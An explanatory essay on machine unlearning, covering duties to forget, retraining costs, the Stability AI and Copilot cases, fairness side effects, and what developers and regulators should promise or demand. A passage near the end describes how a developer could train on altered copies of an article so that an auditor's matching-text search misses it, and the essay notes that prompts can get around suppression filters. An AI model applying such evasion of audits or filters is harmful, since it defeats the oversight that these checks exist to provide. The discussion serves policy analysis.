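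**Never knowing, or forgetting exactly,** means that the developer either never trained the model on the information or retrained it from scratch without it. Aslam and colleagues link this mode to "epistemic innocence", the idea that knowing less, or even having some false beliefs, can improve someone's overall understanding. They use this idea to question developers' assumption that more data is always better.

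Epistemic innocence is an odd basis for Susan's claim, because it concerns what is good for the knower rather than for the person known. Basu draws a better one from the legal doctrine of the "fruit of the poisonous tree", under which American courts exclude even true evidence if the authorities obtained it by violating a defendant's rights. Basu extends this to everyday life, arguing that we should, other things being equal, forget what we learned by violating someone's privacy.

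Exact unlearning may produce the same model as never training on the data, but the two are not morally equivalent. A company that retrains its model without the data after three years has still had three years' use of it, and may owe people something for that.

Knowing and then forgetting imperfectly corresponds to approximate unlearning, after which the information might resurface. Aslam and colleagues draw on Zagzebski's account of intellectual virtues, which are character traits such as open-mindedness. They propose that a disposition to forget what is false, harmful or no longer useful is also a virtue, and cite Basu for the view that forgetting can be a duty. They think developers may have a greater responsibility to provide active forgetting because it is probably easier to engineer in machines than in people.

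They doubt that current methods are good enough and cite researchers who acknowledge the limits of their own methods. One team, which removed artists' styles from image generators, conceded that "highly adversarial prompts may still trigger partial leakage."

Suppression means knowing something but not acting on it. Aslam and colleagues don't consider this true forgetting, and connect it to "epistemic responsibility", which includes recognising when to withhold what one knows. A model can't be responsible in this way, but the people who run it can hold it to similar rules. Discretion is often all that people owe each other; patients, for example, want their doctors to keep their secrets rather than forget them.

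Aslam and colleagues recommend that developers say which mode they are aiming for and, if they choose a weaker one, explain publicly why people's claims don't justify the cost of the strongest mode.

### Would a perfect filter be enough?

Aslam and colleagues use an analogy with surveillance to argue that suppression may not be enough even if it never fails. Imagine a state that collects detailed records of where its citizens go and promises never to use or share them. Even a convincing promise doesn't address the citizens' complaint that the state should not have the records at all. People may have the same complaint about a model that encodes information about them without their consent.

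The analogy is convincing when a company has gathered private information without permission. Like the state, the company can still break its promise by switching off the filter or selling the model to someone who will. But most training lacks some of what makes state surveillance frightening. A state that tracks its citizens can look up any one of them and use the police to act on what it finds, whereas a developer that copies billions of web pages usually doesn't know that Susan is on one of them. The analogy is therefore weaker for something she posted publicly than for her hospital records.

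One of Basu's remarks supports the opposite conclusion. She writes that if we could remember something without letting it affect us, there might be no duty to forget it, although she would say that we were already treating it as forgotten. By that standard, a model has forgotten Susan's number if the number never affects what the model does, even if its parameters still encode it.

Both positions are plausible because they concern different wrongs. Storing numbers in a file does not involve thinking badly of Susan, so it is hard to see how storage alone could wrong her in the way that her mother's belief might. But the company can wrong her by keeping something it had no right to take. A perfect filter is therefore probably enough if the company was entitled to collect the information, but not otherwise. Real filters fail, so people often have reason to ask for more.

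### Does the ability to retrain create a duty?

The principle that "ought implies can" means nobody has a duty to do the impossible. If you embarrass yourself in front of a friend, you can't demand that she erase the memory exactly, because human memory doesn't allow it. A developer, however, can retrain a model from scratch. Aslam and colleagues conclude that people can legitimately demand more forgetting from developers than from each other, and that stronger forms of forgetting "may now also be obligatory".

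Floridi uses the same principle to protect developers. He warns that demanding an impossible change in how they do something can amount to demanding that they stop doing it. His example is Italy's 2023 order, which led OpenAI to suspend ChatGPT there.

The principle can only rule a duty out. Being able to give a stranger one of your kidneys doesn't mean that you must. Likewise, the possibility of retraining removes one of the developer's excuses, but it takes a further reason, such as harm or lack of consent, to show that the developer ought to retrain. Aslam and colleagues are therefore right to say "may".

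Being unable to retrain a model is also a weaker excuse than it first appears, because the company can still stop using the model. A developer that made retraining impossible through its own carelessness has a poor excuse, just as a borrower who gambled away a loan still owes the money. The comparison doesn't hold if the developer deleted the training data for a good reason, such as protecting the people in it.

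Basu thinks worries about control over memory distract from the real issue. We hold people responsible for forgetting a friend's birthday, even though nobody can choose at will what to forget. People also have some indirect control over their memories, which often fade if they don't revisit them. Similarly, developers have the most control before training starts, when they choose the data and decide whether to keep the records they would need to remove it later.

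### When is cost a good reason to refuse?

Retraining can be very expensive but still possible, so the principle that "ought implies can" doesn't settle whether a developer may refuse because of the cost. But if the duty to forget is only prima facie, a large enough cost can outweigh it. For example, a company need not spend $100 million to make its model forget that someone came second in a school spelling competition.

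Retraining costs less per person when one run covers many requests. If 20,000 people have good claims, the same $100 million comes to $5,000 each. Ken Ziyu Liu suggests that developers collect requests and satisfy them together when they next retrain, and that policymakers could require regular retraining at intervals developers can afford.

How much unlearning is owed also depends on who would bear the burden. Lower profits for a company that took data without permission are a weak reason to refuse, while harm to other people is a better one. Hine, Novelli and colleagues (2024) argue in *Supporting Trustworthy AI Through Machine Unlearning* that retraining models every time a dataset changes would greatly damage the environment.

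A developer can often reduce the burden of unlearning by planning ahead. Porter and colleagues recommend full retraining as the default for small models, and for high-risk models when the number of deletions and other practical constraints allow it. Developers that expect frequent or large deletions should split the training data from the outset, as in SISA. A hospital that can retrain its model in an afternoon can hardly argue that retraining is too burdensome. That argument is also weaker for a company that failed to prepare for predictable requests than for one that did prepare.

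The cost of retraining can therefore justify a developer's refusal to retrain now, but it rarely justifies doing nothing. The developer can usually still filter the information and leave the data out of its next model, which adds little to the cost of training. If the harm is grave and filtering doesn't prevent it, the developer may have to withdraw the model.

### What Stability AI removed and what it kept

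Aslam and colleagues argue that exact unlearning is more feasible than developers suggest, and their main evidence is Stability AI's decisions about its image generator, Stable Diffusion. Version 1.5 was trained on LAION-5B, a dataset compiled largely by crawling the web. The dataset's makers tried to detect and filter out sexual images of minors, but a great deal of explicit material remained, and Hine and colleagues report that it included images of child abuse.

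For Stable Diffusion 2.0, Stability AI filtered the training data more strictly and trained a new model from scratch. The model was less able to produce explicit pictures, but it also got worse in some ways the company didn't want. Aslam and colleagues count this retraining as a form of exact unlearning.

Artists complained instead that version 1.5 could closely imitate their styles, and they demanded that Stability AI take their works out of the training data. The company's founder, Emad Mostaque, confirmed that it had left them in. According to the headline of an article in *The Verge* cited by Aslam and colleagues, the new version also made copying artists harder. But that was at most suppression, because the model had still learned from their work.

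The company later let artists opt out before it trained version 3.0. According to Hine and colleagues, it gave them "around a couple of weeks" to do so. Aslam and colleagues object that opting out shifts the burden to the artists, who have to find out about the scheme and tag their own images.

Stability AI was retraining anyway, so the cost of retraining can't explain why it kept the artists' works. Finding the works would have taken effort, since software can recognise nudity more easily than it can recognise every picture by a particular artist. But the later opt-out suggests the company could have removed at least the works that artists pointed out. Aslam and colleagues suggest the company may have kept them to preserve the model's performance or please users who liked the results. If so, the works were valuable to the company, which strengthens the artists' claim to payment.

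Training an image generator takes far less computation than training a leading language model, so the case doesn't show that the developer of such a language model could retrain after every complaint. It does show a limit of exact unlearning. A clean version 2.0 couldn't undo the release of version 1.5, because people had already downloaded the earlier versions, which still circulate through unofficial channels. Aslam and colleagues ask whether the company should have released version 1.5 at all, or trained it on such a dataset.

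### Did GitHub's filter give programmers what they were owed?

Aslam and colleagues' example of the weakest mode is the filter that stops GitHub Copilot from reproducing public code exactly. Some of Copilot's training code was under the GPL, a licence that lets anyone reuse a program on conditions such as keeping copyright notices and sharing modified versions under the same licence. Programmers sued over Copilot's near-copies of code. GitHub and Microsoft could have asked OpenAI to retrain the underlying model, Codex, without the disputed code, but they chose the filter.

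Aslam and colleagues call suppression the easiest and cheapest response but warn that the code could resurface at any time. A filter for exact matches may also miss a copy that differs only in its variable names.

But these programmers may have deserved credit more than removal. They had published their code for others to study and reuse, so it is hard to argue that nobody should have learned from it. Their better complaint is that Copilot could pass on their code without credit or the licence terms. A tool that named the source and licence would address that complaint more directly than unlearning. GitHub took a step in this direction in 2023 by announcing "code referencing", a feature that shows users public code matching a suggestion.

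### Paying people instead

Some people may prefer compensation to deletion. Ken Ziyu Liu imagines that Bob has eaten Alice's cheesecake, and that Alice would much rather he paid for it than made himself vomit to restore his stomach to its earlier state. Liu suggests data markets, in which owners receive enough money for their data that they don't want to request unlearning.

Setting a fair price is difficult because the works in a training set can partly replace one another. Liu mentions Shapley values, which come from game theory and average how much each contributor adds over every order in which they could have joined. Suppose a model is worth $10 million with Ana's pictures alone, $10 million with Ben's alone and $12 million with both. Ana adds $10 million if she joins first and $2 million if she joins second, so her Shapley value is $6 million, as is Ben's.

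If Ana makes the developer unlearn her pictures, however, the model loses only $2 million in value, because it can learn most of the same things from Ben's. When thousands of artists have similar styles, removing one artist's work may hardly affect the model, so payment could be worth more to that artist than removal. If they all withdrew their work, the developer would lose much more.

Payment works best for claims about ownership. It doesn't protect Susan from a stalker, and a patient who would never have agreed to sell their records has good reason to reject money in place of consent. Some artists also don't want their work in a model at any price. If a company can take their work first and pay later, it has in effect forced them to sell.

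### The case against forgetting

Unlearning could damage public memory. Floridi warns that autocrats could use it for censorship and propaganda on the scale of Orwell's *1984*. Aslam and colleagues, citing Chen's *Digital amnesia* (2025), are similarly concerned that powerful actors might remove knowledge from models to serve political or commercial interests.

Societies sometimes have reason to forget. *…And if there was also a duty to forget*, an essay in the *International Review of the Red Cross*, argues for remembrance where possible but accepts that forgetting is sometimes the only safe choice. *Political Forgetting* (2026) describes calls to forget that usually follow a deep conflict, and treats this kind of forgetting as a coordinated reduction in an issue's prominence in civic life, which doesn't require destroying the record.

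Removing a subject from a widely used model could erase it more thoroughly than rulers erased people from history, and the model's users might not notice. Basu observes that the gaps those rulers left could help historians work out who was missing. A chatbot that has unlearned a massacre may give a fluent account of the period without mentioning it.

Makovska, Fletcher and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Undone*, point out that developers also cause forgetting when they leave people or events out of a dataset. Refusing all unlearning requests would therefore not make a model's memory neutral. They also describe how forgetting might protect the public from Russian disinformation, which can distort chatbots' answers when it is common in the training text. But whoever decides what counts as disinformation could use that power to censor.

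These dangers are a good reason to restrict who can demand that a model forget public events, and to require developers to disclose what kinds of material they remove. Data protection law already makes exceptions for free expression. The dangers hardly apply to private phone numbers, which the public has no need to remember.

Other people also have an interest in accurate models. Porter and colleagues give the example of a skin-disease model that unlearns melanoma cases from one group and then performs worse for patients with similar skin. Floridi cites a paper by Koch and Soll whose title includes the claim that unlearning with SISA "comes at the expense of minority classes". The people who most need to withdraw their data may therefore belong to groups whose other members would be harmed most by its removal.

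Porter and colleagues propose that hospitals set limits in advance on how much worse a model may become after unlearning, check the results for each vulnerable group, and restore the previous version if the new one fails. Restoring it protects future patients, but the previous version is still influenced by the data of the person who withdrew. If that person never gave valid consent, it would be fairer to suspend the model or find replacement data from willing patients. Medical researchers already accept that people may withhold data that could help others.

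Another objection, for which Aslam and colleagues cite Ratner and Moeslund (2025), is that running a technical procedure can replace genuine attention to people's rights. A company might send Susan an automatic message that it has processed her unlearning request, without finding out why she made it or whether the number still appears. She may also deserve an explanation, an apology or a change in how the company collects data. Susan may still need unlearning, since the objection is to treating it as sufficient.

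Easy unlearning could also encourage developers to take more data without permission. Floridi expects some to decide that it is better to ask forgiveness than permission, and thinks this has already happened with social media, where companies collect first and block later if they have to. Hine and colleagues warn against giving developers "*carte blanche*" to train on anything because they can remove it later. Most people will never learn that a developer used their data, so a developer that removes data only after complaints will keep most of what it took.

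Better unlearning methods would make it more tempting for developers to use data without permission and remove it later, but withholding these methods would hurt the people who need their data removed. It would be better to hold developers responsible for taking the data as well as for keeping it. If a company had to pay for the period in which it used data without permission, even after successfully unlearning it, asking first would often be cheaper.

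## How can a method succeed at one level and fail at another?

A developer can remove the influence of every document it found and still have a chatbot that repeats their contents. It can also comply fully with a legal settlement without changing its model. Both results are possible because the technical, legal and ethical levels have different standards of success.

### Hiding content and removing data

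Bogen and colleagues describe five mismatches between what people want from unlearning and what its methods do. One is that suppressing outputs isn't a substitute for removing training data. The content may still be in the parameters, where it can resurface or affect other answers, so a filter probably wouldn't satisfy a law that explicitly required removal. Suppression can also require a company to collect more of the material. Facebook once asked people to upload the intimate images they wanted to keep off its site, so that it could recognise and remove copies.

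Conversely, removing data doesn't guarantee that a model will stop producing similar outputs. Developers often can't tell which documents they would have to remove. If they remove too few, the model can reconstruct the content from the rest. To stop a model from drawing Spider-Man, they could delete everything about comic books, spiders and the colours red and blue, but the model would then lose much more than the ability to draw Spider-Man.

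Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, measured how often a model can complete text that was deleted from its training data. They trained models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, gave each one the first 25 tokens of every training document, and recorded where it produced the next 25 exactly. The model with 1.6 billion parameters did so for 151,598 passages. They then deleted all exact copies of these passages from the training data and trained new models from scratch. The new models still completed up to 40% of the deleted passages.

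The researchers looked up some of the passages that had survived and found near-duplicates of every one in the training data. They then deleted any stretch of text that shared even five consecutive tokens with a passage. The new models completed only about 1% of the passages, and many of those they completed were easy to predict, such as counting in Roman numerals. But such a strict search also deletes unrelated text, since five tokens can be an ordinary phrase.

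The rest of the training data matters even more when the target is a skill. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in its own apps and said it would publish the model's parameters by 4 November. It had left material about cyberattacks out of the training data to limit misuse once anyone could download the model. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the released version still solved 81% of the tasks in a test on exploiting real software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with the material and 33.3% for the company's earlier model, Kimi K3.

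Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot removed security material from two later stages of training but kept the general coding tasks. Removing the material doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but the model lost only about a sixth of its improvement over K3. Moonshot built the new model on K3 rather than starting from scratch, so anything K3 had already learned about hacking could remain. General programming probably accounts for much of the rest of the model's hacking ability, since exploiting a flaw in a program takes many of the same skills as fixing it.

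If the forget set is the material that Moonshot left out, the released model is a good stand-in for the retrained reference. Exact unlearning should therefore have lowered the other version's score to about 81%, and no further. The method would have fully succeeded in the technical sense, but the model could still exploit four in five of these flaws.

Whether 81% is low enough depends on the aim. Moonshot wanted to avoid extending what freely available models can do. DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same test, so the released version met that aim and the other version would not have. Moonshot's cuts fell far short of the stricter aim that no downloadable model be good at hacking.

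Bogen and colleagues warn policymakers against hoping for a model that can do "everything but X". They compare this hope to what the computer scientist Ed Felten calls the "Fallacy of the Almost-General-Purpose Computer". They give the example of a toaster, which can't design a bioweapon but also can't do much besides make toast.

### Prompts, uses and side effects

Another mismatch arises because a model's outputs depend on the prompt as well as the model. Suppose a developer retrains a model without one man's medical records. A user then tells the model the man's age and address and asks about his health. The model correctly infers that he is ill because it has learned from the records of similar people.

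His records no longer influence the model, so the developer has succeeded at the technical level. If he objected only to the use of his records without consent, he may have no further complaint, provided the other records and the details in the prompt were properly obtained. If he wanted to keep his illness secret, retraining has not helped him. Users can also paste unlearned material into a prompt, and the model can then reason about it as if it had never been removed.

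Outputs also differ from how people use them. Someone who already has a recipe for a toxic molecule may ask a chatbot to explain one chemical reaction in it. The explanation may be harmless by itself and still be the one piece this person was missing. Unlearning can't change what users already know or what they intend to do.

The last mismatch is that unlearning can have unintended effects. *Bias Redistribution in Visual Machine Unlearning* (2026) gives an example from CLIP, a family of models that match pictures with text. The researchers had the models sort photographs of celebrities by age and gender, then tried to make them forget the category of young women. The models tended to label the same faces as old women instead. One of the methods changes the weight of a text prompt, so this is evidence about suppression rather than removing training data.

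### Forty posts about Dorian

Aslam and colleagues imagine that anonymous forum posts falsely accused a man called Dorian of fraud. The posts have since disappeared from the web, but a developer had already trained a language model on them. Because Dorian's name is unusual, the model links it closely to the accusations and mentions them even when users ask about something else. The developer tries to remove this link while keeping the model's descriptions of Dorian as an innovative entrepreneur and a skilled gardener. Aslam and colleagues classify this as forgetting imperfectly, the middle of their three modes.

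The following details are invented. Dorian lives in France and demands erasure under the GDPR. The developer runs the chatbot itself and still has the training text. It searches for his name and finds 40 posts, but misses three copies that misspell his surname. It then considers four responses. One is fine-tuning, a short period of further training that makes the accusations less likely to appear.

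| Response | Technical level | Legal level | Ethical level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the 40 stored posts and do nothing else | Fails, because the parameters don't change | Fails, because the chatbot still gives out false information about him | Fails, because the harm continues |
| Filter the chatbot's outputs | Fails, because the posts still influence the parameters | **Unsettled.** The French authority would accept an effective filter if retraining were disproportionate, but the EU's Court of Justice hasn't ruled on this | Partly succeeds, because it prevents much of the harm but may miss hints |
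| Fine-tune the model against the claims | Unproven, and probably fails | **Unsettled.** The European Data Protection Board hasn't said whether this counts as erasure. Much would depend on whether people can still extract the claims | Partly succeeds, but the claims may return and the model may lose true facts about him |
| Retrain without the 40 posts | Succeeds for the 40 posts, although the three copies still influence the model | **Unsettled.** His right covers his personal data, not only the posts the developer found, and it is unclear whether a careful but incomplete search is enough | Depends on whether the chatbot still accuses him |

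Regulators disagree least about whether deleting only the stored posts is enough. Even Hamburg's data protection authority, which denies that a model's parameters contain personal data, thinks people can demand erasure from a chatbot's outputs. A developer that filtered outputs or fine-tuned the model would still have to delete the stored posts.

The accusations against Dorian are harder to filter out than a phone number. Software can recognise a phone number in almost any answer, but a false accusation looks like a true one. A filter that blocked all accusations of fraud against named people would also block reports about convicted fraudsters. A filter for Dorian alone would have to store his name next to the accusation, and it would probably miss an answer that merely advised an investor to be careful with him. If the developer blocked his name completely, potential customers couldn't ask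 the chatbot about his business.

If the developer fine-tunes the model to say that Dorian was falsely accused of fraud, the answer is accurate but still tells people about the accusation. If the developer trains the model to avoid the subject, a differently worded question may bring the claims back. The developer also can't assume that the result matches a retrained model, since Yu and colleagues showed that simple methods of this kind give different results for models with different training histories.

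Retraining takes far more computation than the other responses, but it might still fail Dorian because of the three copies. Liu and colleagues' retrained models completed deleted passages with the help of near-duplicates. *Forgetting Similar Samples* (2026) tested unlearning on four datasets containing examples similar to the ones being unlearned. Many methods dealt only with the original examples, and the similar ones undermined the result. Even retraining from scratch fell short of what people expect from unlearning. Neither study was about accusations against a person, but if a model is trained on few other pages about Dorian, three could be enough for it to connect him with fraud.

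In that case the developer would have achieved exact unlearning of the forget set it chose, but its chatbot would still call Dorian a fraudster. A better unlearning method wouldn't help, because the problem is how the developer searched for data to forget. It needs to look for posts about the accusation as well as exact matches to his name.

None of the four responses makes up for harm already done. Some users may have read the accusations and decided not to do business with Dorian. He might reasonably want the developer to publish a correction or compensate him, but retraining the model provides neither.

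### When the technical and legal results differ

A company can remove data's influence from a model and still breach its legal duty. Suppose Everalbum, the photo app company, had used a certified method to remove its users' data from its face recognition models, and had kept the models. The models might have been almost indistinguishable from ones trained without the data, but keeping them would have broken the US Federal Trade Commission's order to delete them.

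Timing can have the same effect. If Dorian's developer ignored him for a year and then retrained its model without any of the 43 posts, it would have removed their influence completely but still broken the GDPR, which normally gives a company one month to respond.

A company can also meet its legal duty without removing the data's influence on a model. Anthropic's settlement in *Bartz* required it to destroy pirated files but not to change any model. The outcome for Dorian would depend on where he lived. In California, he probably couldn't use the right to deletion against a developer that had copied the posts from a public forum, because the developer hadn't collected them from him. The developer would comply with that law without doing anything, although Dorian might have a claim under another law, such as defamation.

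A rule that defines a copy too narrowly can also succeed at one level and fail at another. Liu and colleagues took a text of about 1,000 characters that the models couldn't have seen and created up to 2,000 altered versions, replacing about half of the tokens at random in each one. After brief training on these versions, even a 500-million-parameter model could reproduce the original word for word.

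Suppose a settlement barred a developer from training on an author's article, and defined a copy as any text that matched the article for 50 tokens in a row. A dishonest developer could train on altered versions, show an auditor that its data contained no copies, and still have a model that recites the article. The developer would have obeyed the settlement's wording but defeated its purpose. A court might recognize the evasion, but a program that searches for matching text would not detect it.

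### When a company honours every request and someone still loses

*Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning* (Cianfarani and Cohen, 2026) gives an example in which other people's deletions harm someone who never made a request. A company lets the public test a model before publishing its parameters. Bob finds that the model doesn't reveal his personal information, so he doesn't ask for deletion. The company then unlearns the data of everyone who did ask and publishes the final model, which does reveal Bob's information. He can't do anything about it because the parameters are already public.

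This could happen because deleting some examples changes how a model treats the others. Cianfarani and Cohen cite an experiment in which Carlini and others removed the training examples most vulnerable to membership inference, a way of detecting what a model was trained on. Other examples then became more vulnerable. In Bob's case, the company may have unlearned all the requested data exactly and met its duty to everyone who asked. But it still treated him unfairly, because it asked him to decide based on one model and then published another.

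Deletions can also harm the group that asks for them. Researchers often test unlearning by deleting examples at random, but Cianfarani and Cohen point out that real requests will depend on people's wishes, characteristics and social circles. If members of a minority have more reason to distrust a company, they may withdraw more of their data than others. The model will then make decisions about that minority based on fewer examples.

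Oesterling, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Fair Machine Unlearning*, measure this kind of harm with equalised odds. A model satisfies equalised odds if people with the same true outcome are equally likely to get a favourable decision, whichever group they belong to. For a lender, the true outcome is whether an applicant would repay. The departure from equalised odds between groups a and b is

½(|T_a − T_b| + |F_a − F_b|),

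where T is the share of a group's applicants who would repay and whose loans the model approves, out of all those who would repay. F is the corresponding share among those who would not repay.

Suppose that, before any deletions, a lender's model approves 90% of majority applicants who would repay and 86% of minority applicants who would. Among applicants who wouldn't repay, it approves 10% of the majority and 12% of the minority. The departure is the average of the two gaps, ½(4 + 2) = 3 percentage points. Many minority customers then have their records deleted, and the lender retrains the model from scratch. Approval rates for the majority stay the same, but the model now approves only 70% of minority applicants who would repay and 22% of those who wouldn't. The departure rises to ½(20 + 12) = 16 percentage points.

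The lender has used exact unlearning, so the technical result is perfect, and it has met its duty to erase the records. But minority applicants who would repay are now refused much more often, including some who asked for deletion. Those who asked had to choose between privacy and fair treatment, whereas a majority customer can withdraw with little harm because the model still has plenty of records from similar people.

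Few of those who withdrew could have foreseen what the model would do, and the other members of the minority had no say, so the argument that those who withdrew accepted the consequences is weak. The lender may also have broken a law against discrimination. That would also be a legal failure, but of a different duty, so a claim of legal success should always name the law.

Some evidence suggests that such harm is a real risk. Oesterling and colleagues cite *To Be Forgotten or To Be Fair* (2023), an empirical comparison of unlearning methods, for the finding that unlearning can increase disparities between groups. They also cite Koch and Soll, who found that SISA training was incompatible with fairness. This research is about models that make simple classifications, so it doesn't show how often a language model would become worse for the people who withdrew from it.

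Oesterling and colleagues propose a partial solution. Their method trains a simple classifier with a penalty for giving different scores to people in different groups who have the same true outcome. The penalty complicates deletion because it compares people in pairs. If each group has 1,000 members, one person's record may appear in up to 1,000 comparisons. The method accounts for all of these when it updates the model, then uses random noise to hide what remains of the deleted record.

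The unlearned model is provably close to one retrained with the same fairness penalty, in the sense of (ε, δ)-unlearning. The proof requires a bowl-shaped loss, which large language models don't have. The fairness penalty and the noise each reduce accuracy, so a lender that can't accept less accuracy can have more fairness only with a weaker guarantee of deletion, or a stronger guarantee only with less fairness. The mathematics describes this trade-off but doesn't determine which choice is better for the applicants.

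### Are the levels really separate?

One objection is that the three levels depend on one another. Under the GDPR's article on erasure, duties sometimes depend on "available technology and the cost of implementation", for example when a company that has published someone's data must take reasonable steps to inform others who are processing it. France's data protection authority weighs the cost of retraining against the harm. Bogen and colleagues want judges and regulators to define "reasonable best efforts", and expect them to focus on whether a developer took reasonable steps rather than whether the result was perfect. Moral duties also depend on what is possible. A better unlearning method could therefore create legal and moral duties that don't exist today.

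The technical level isn't independent either, because someone has to choose the forget set. If a woman asks a developer to remove her pictures from an image generator, the set could be limited to photographs of her alone, or it could also include family photographs or street scenes with her in the background. Bogen and colleagues find no clear boundary. The choice depends on why she wants the pictures removed and whether her relatives want theirs to stay, and a technical test can't settle either question.

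Even a mathematical guarantee can depend on how people use their rights. Cianfarani and Cohen contrast Bob with Alice, who watches a chatbot change as other people's data is unlearned and asks for deletion once it starts to reveal her personal information. Alice is better protected than Bob, but requests like hers are a problem for some unlearning methods. Earlier research they cite found that SISA's guarantee fails if people choose their requests after seeing how the model has changed. Their requests may then reflect what earlier versions had learned, including from data since deleted.

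The objection is correct, and it rules out treating the levels as three independent checks. But the standards can influence one another without the results always agreeing. One way to test this is to change a single fact in Dorian's case and see which results change:

- **Retraining becomes very cheap.** If the developer is using a filter, the posts influence the model exactly as much as before. But the French authority would have little reason to accept the filter, and the developer could no longer use the cost as a moral excuse.
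- **The accusations turn out to be true, and Dorian is running for office.** A model retrained without the posts would still have lost their influence. But the developer could probably have refused the request, and voters would have good reason to object that it didn't.
- **The Court of Justice rules that parameters never contain personal data.** The developer would no longer have a duty under the GDPR to erase anything from the model itself. The posts would influence the model as before, and Dorian would suffer just as much from a chatbot that calls him a fraudster.

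In each case the technical result stays the same while the legal or ethical result, or both, changes, so the three levels can't just be different names for one question.

A more serious objection is that the separation between levels depends on how we define technical success. Alkhatib and colleagues would judge unlearning by a model's outputs, so a filter that reliably blocked the accusations would pass their test. This definition would remove some of the disagreements between levels, but not all of them. The Munich court banned OpenAI from storing song lyrics in its models as well as from reproducing them, and a patient who never agreed to the use of her records would still have a complaint even if the model passed every output test. Technical success under this definition therefore doesn't guarantee legal or ethical success.

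Separating the levels also helps explain disputes in which both sides are telling the truth. After retraining without the 40 posts, the developer can tell Dorian that it removed the posts it found, and he can reply that the chatbot still calls him a fraudster. He needs a better search for copies. The patient needs the company to stop using her records, which a better filter wouldn't achieve. Deleting the old records more thoroughly would not help the lender's minority applicants, who need a model that treats them fairly. That may require new data from people willing to provide it.

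## What should a developer promise, and what should a regulator ask for?

A developer should promise only what others can check, and should say which data, which law and whose interests the promise concerns. Large developers now mostly promise to keep information out of their chatbots' answers. Computer scientists, lawyers and philosophers have proposed ways to make stronger promises checkable, but a developer can keep most of those promises only if it prepared for deletion before training the model.

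### What large developers say they do

A person can ask OpenAI to stop information about them "from appearing in ChatGPT responses", according to OpenAI's *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT*. OpenAI uses the same procedure whether people call the request "erasure", "objection" or the "right to be forgotten". The person must prove their identity, link to the chats that contained the information, and explain why it is inaccurate, excessive, irrelevant or out of date. OpenAI then weighs their privacy against freedom of expression and the public interest. It considers, among other things, whether they have a public role, how old and sensitive the information is, and whether they were a child at the time.

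Susan could probably meet these conditions, but Dorian would find it harder. OpenAI relies on the evidence people send and doesn't investigate disputed facts, so he would have to show that he didn't commit fraud. A court decision would help, but he is unlikely to have one about anonymous posts that have disappeared.

People have more control over what they typed themselves. Under OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy*, updated in August 2026, the company removes deleted conversations from its systems within 30 days. It can keep a conversation for legal or security reasons, or if the user allowed training on it and OpenAI has already de-identified it and separated it from the account. That separation protects the user's privacy but makes the conversation hard to find if the user later wants it out of the training data. OpenAI will consider requests to correct false statements, subject to the law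 and "the technical capabilities of our models".

Anthropic acknowledges that its training data incidentally includes names, contact information and biographical details. It adds that laws such as the GDPR give people rights to object and to request erasure or correction.

OpenAI's emphasis on outputs matches what experts told data protection regulators in July 2025 at a roundtable held by the non-profit Future of Privacy Forum. *Technologist Roundtable* (Gray and Smith, 2025) reports that the experts agreed that developers did not yet routinely use exact or approximate unlearning, and that most relied on suppression filters. One expert objected that users can get around filters, and argued that what a model stores matters regardless of what it usually outputs. The roundtable is useful evidence about industry practice, but it is not independent support for the conclusions of the paper by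 Bogen and colleagues, because two of the four academics who attended had co-written that paper.

A filter may be all Susan needs, but the developer shouldn't tell her that it has erased her number from the model.

### What would make a stronger claim checkable?

Aslam and colleagues want developers to name the mode of forgetting they aim for, and find companies' current claims ambiguous on this point. They cite a 2025 post by the company Hirundo about removing bias from the model Llama 4 Scout. They also want regulators to specify which mode the law requires. For example, a regulator might demand something close to exact forgetting for sensitive personal data but accept suppression for some public information.

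Naming a mode would be easy, and it would stop companies from presenting a filter as deletion. However, it would show only what the developer intended. A company could announce that it was aiming for exact forgetting and fall well short.

Yoon and colleagues propose a way to measure the result. A developer that claims to have removed data's influence should name its reference model, say how it made that model, and explain what the model does and doesn't stand in for. If full retraining is infeasible, they suggest three substitutes, each of which has a weakness:

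- **A repeat of one training stage without the forget set.** This works only if the forget set was confined to that stage.
- **A smaller model retrained without the forget set.** It may not behave like the large one.
- **The last checkpoint from before the model saw the forget set.** It also lacks everything the model learned afterwards.

The developer should then report how much the unlearned model differs from the reference. Yoon and colleagues want this comparison to cover ordinary tasks and derived capabilities as well as questions about the forget set. They would also check whether further training brings back the forgotten material more readily in the unlearned model than in the reference. Triantafillou and colleagues ask researchers to state exactly which problem they are trying to solve, and developers should state this too.

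The tests must also fit the promise. Experts at the roundtable said that a promise not to reproduce a text needs a test for copying, while a promise to hide facts about a person needs a test that detects those facts in any wording. *Generative Model Unlearning* (2025), a survey, warns that broad benchmarks can miss damage to material close to the target. In Dorian's case, the developer should check that the model can still describe his business and his gardening.

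One expert pointed out that such tests measure how likely a system is to behave as intended, so they can't give a yes or no. Suppose a developer makes 1,000 independent attempts to get Susan's number and the chatbot never gives it. The developer can then be 95% confident that prompts of that kind produce the number less than about 0.3% of the time. The developer learns little about other kinds of prompts, which a determined stalker might try.

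Bogen and colleagues want regulators to define "reasonable best efforts". In their example, a company does its best to remove certain training data and suppress related information, and the regulator doesn't seek massive fines if an output still resembles what the company removed. They also want experts to test each method against the particular law it is meant to satisfy.

Requiring reasonable efforts is fairer to developers than demanding perfection, which nobody can guarantee. But a developer could claim that "reasonable" means whatever it already does, which is usually filtering. Regulators can prevent this by listing the efforts they expect, which should include naming a mode of forgetting and stating a reference model. A developer that makes reasonable efforts should be protected from punishment, but it should still have to fix the chatbot if it gives out Susan's number.

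### What a regulator can demand

Hutson, Whitney and Conrad (2026), in *Forget Me Not?*, an article in the *Columbia Science and Technology Law Review*, suggest how regulators could use unlearning in practice. They write mainly about American enforcers such as the FTC and state attorneys general. In an investigation, they would have the regulator ask whether the company can remove a consumer's data from its model on request and, if not, why not. The regulator should also obtain:

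- a list of the company's unlearning methods, what triggers each one and how quickly the company promises to act;
- diagrams that show whether it trained parts of its system on separate data;
- digital fingerprints of retrained models, so that an expert can repeat the retraining and compare the results;
- the filter rules it added in response to particular requests.

The regulator could meanwhile order the company not to train on suspect data, and could prompt the model to see whether it outputs personal information.

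The question about the company's abilities is probably the most useful of these, because it can reveal a lack of preparation before anyone needs a deletion. The fingerprints would be stronger evidence, but they require exactly repeatable training, which nobody has yet shown for a leading language model.

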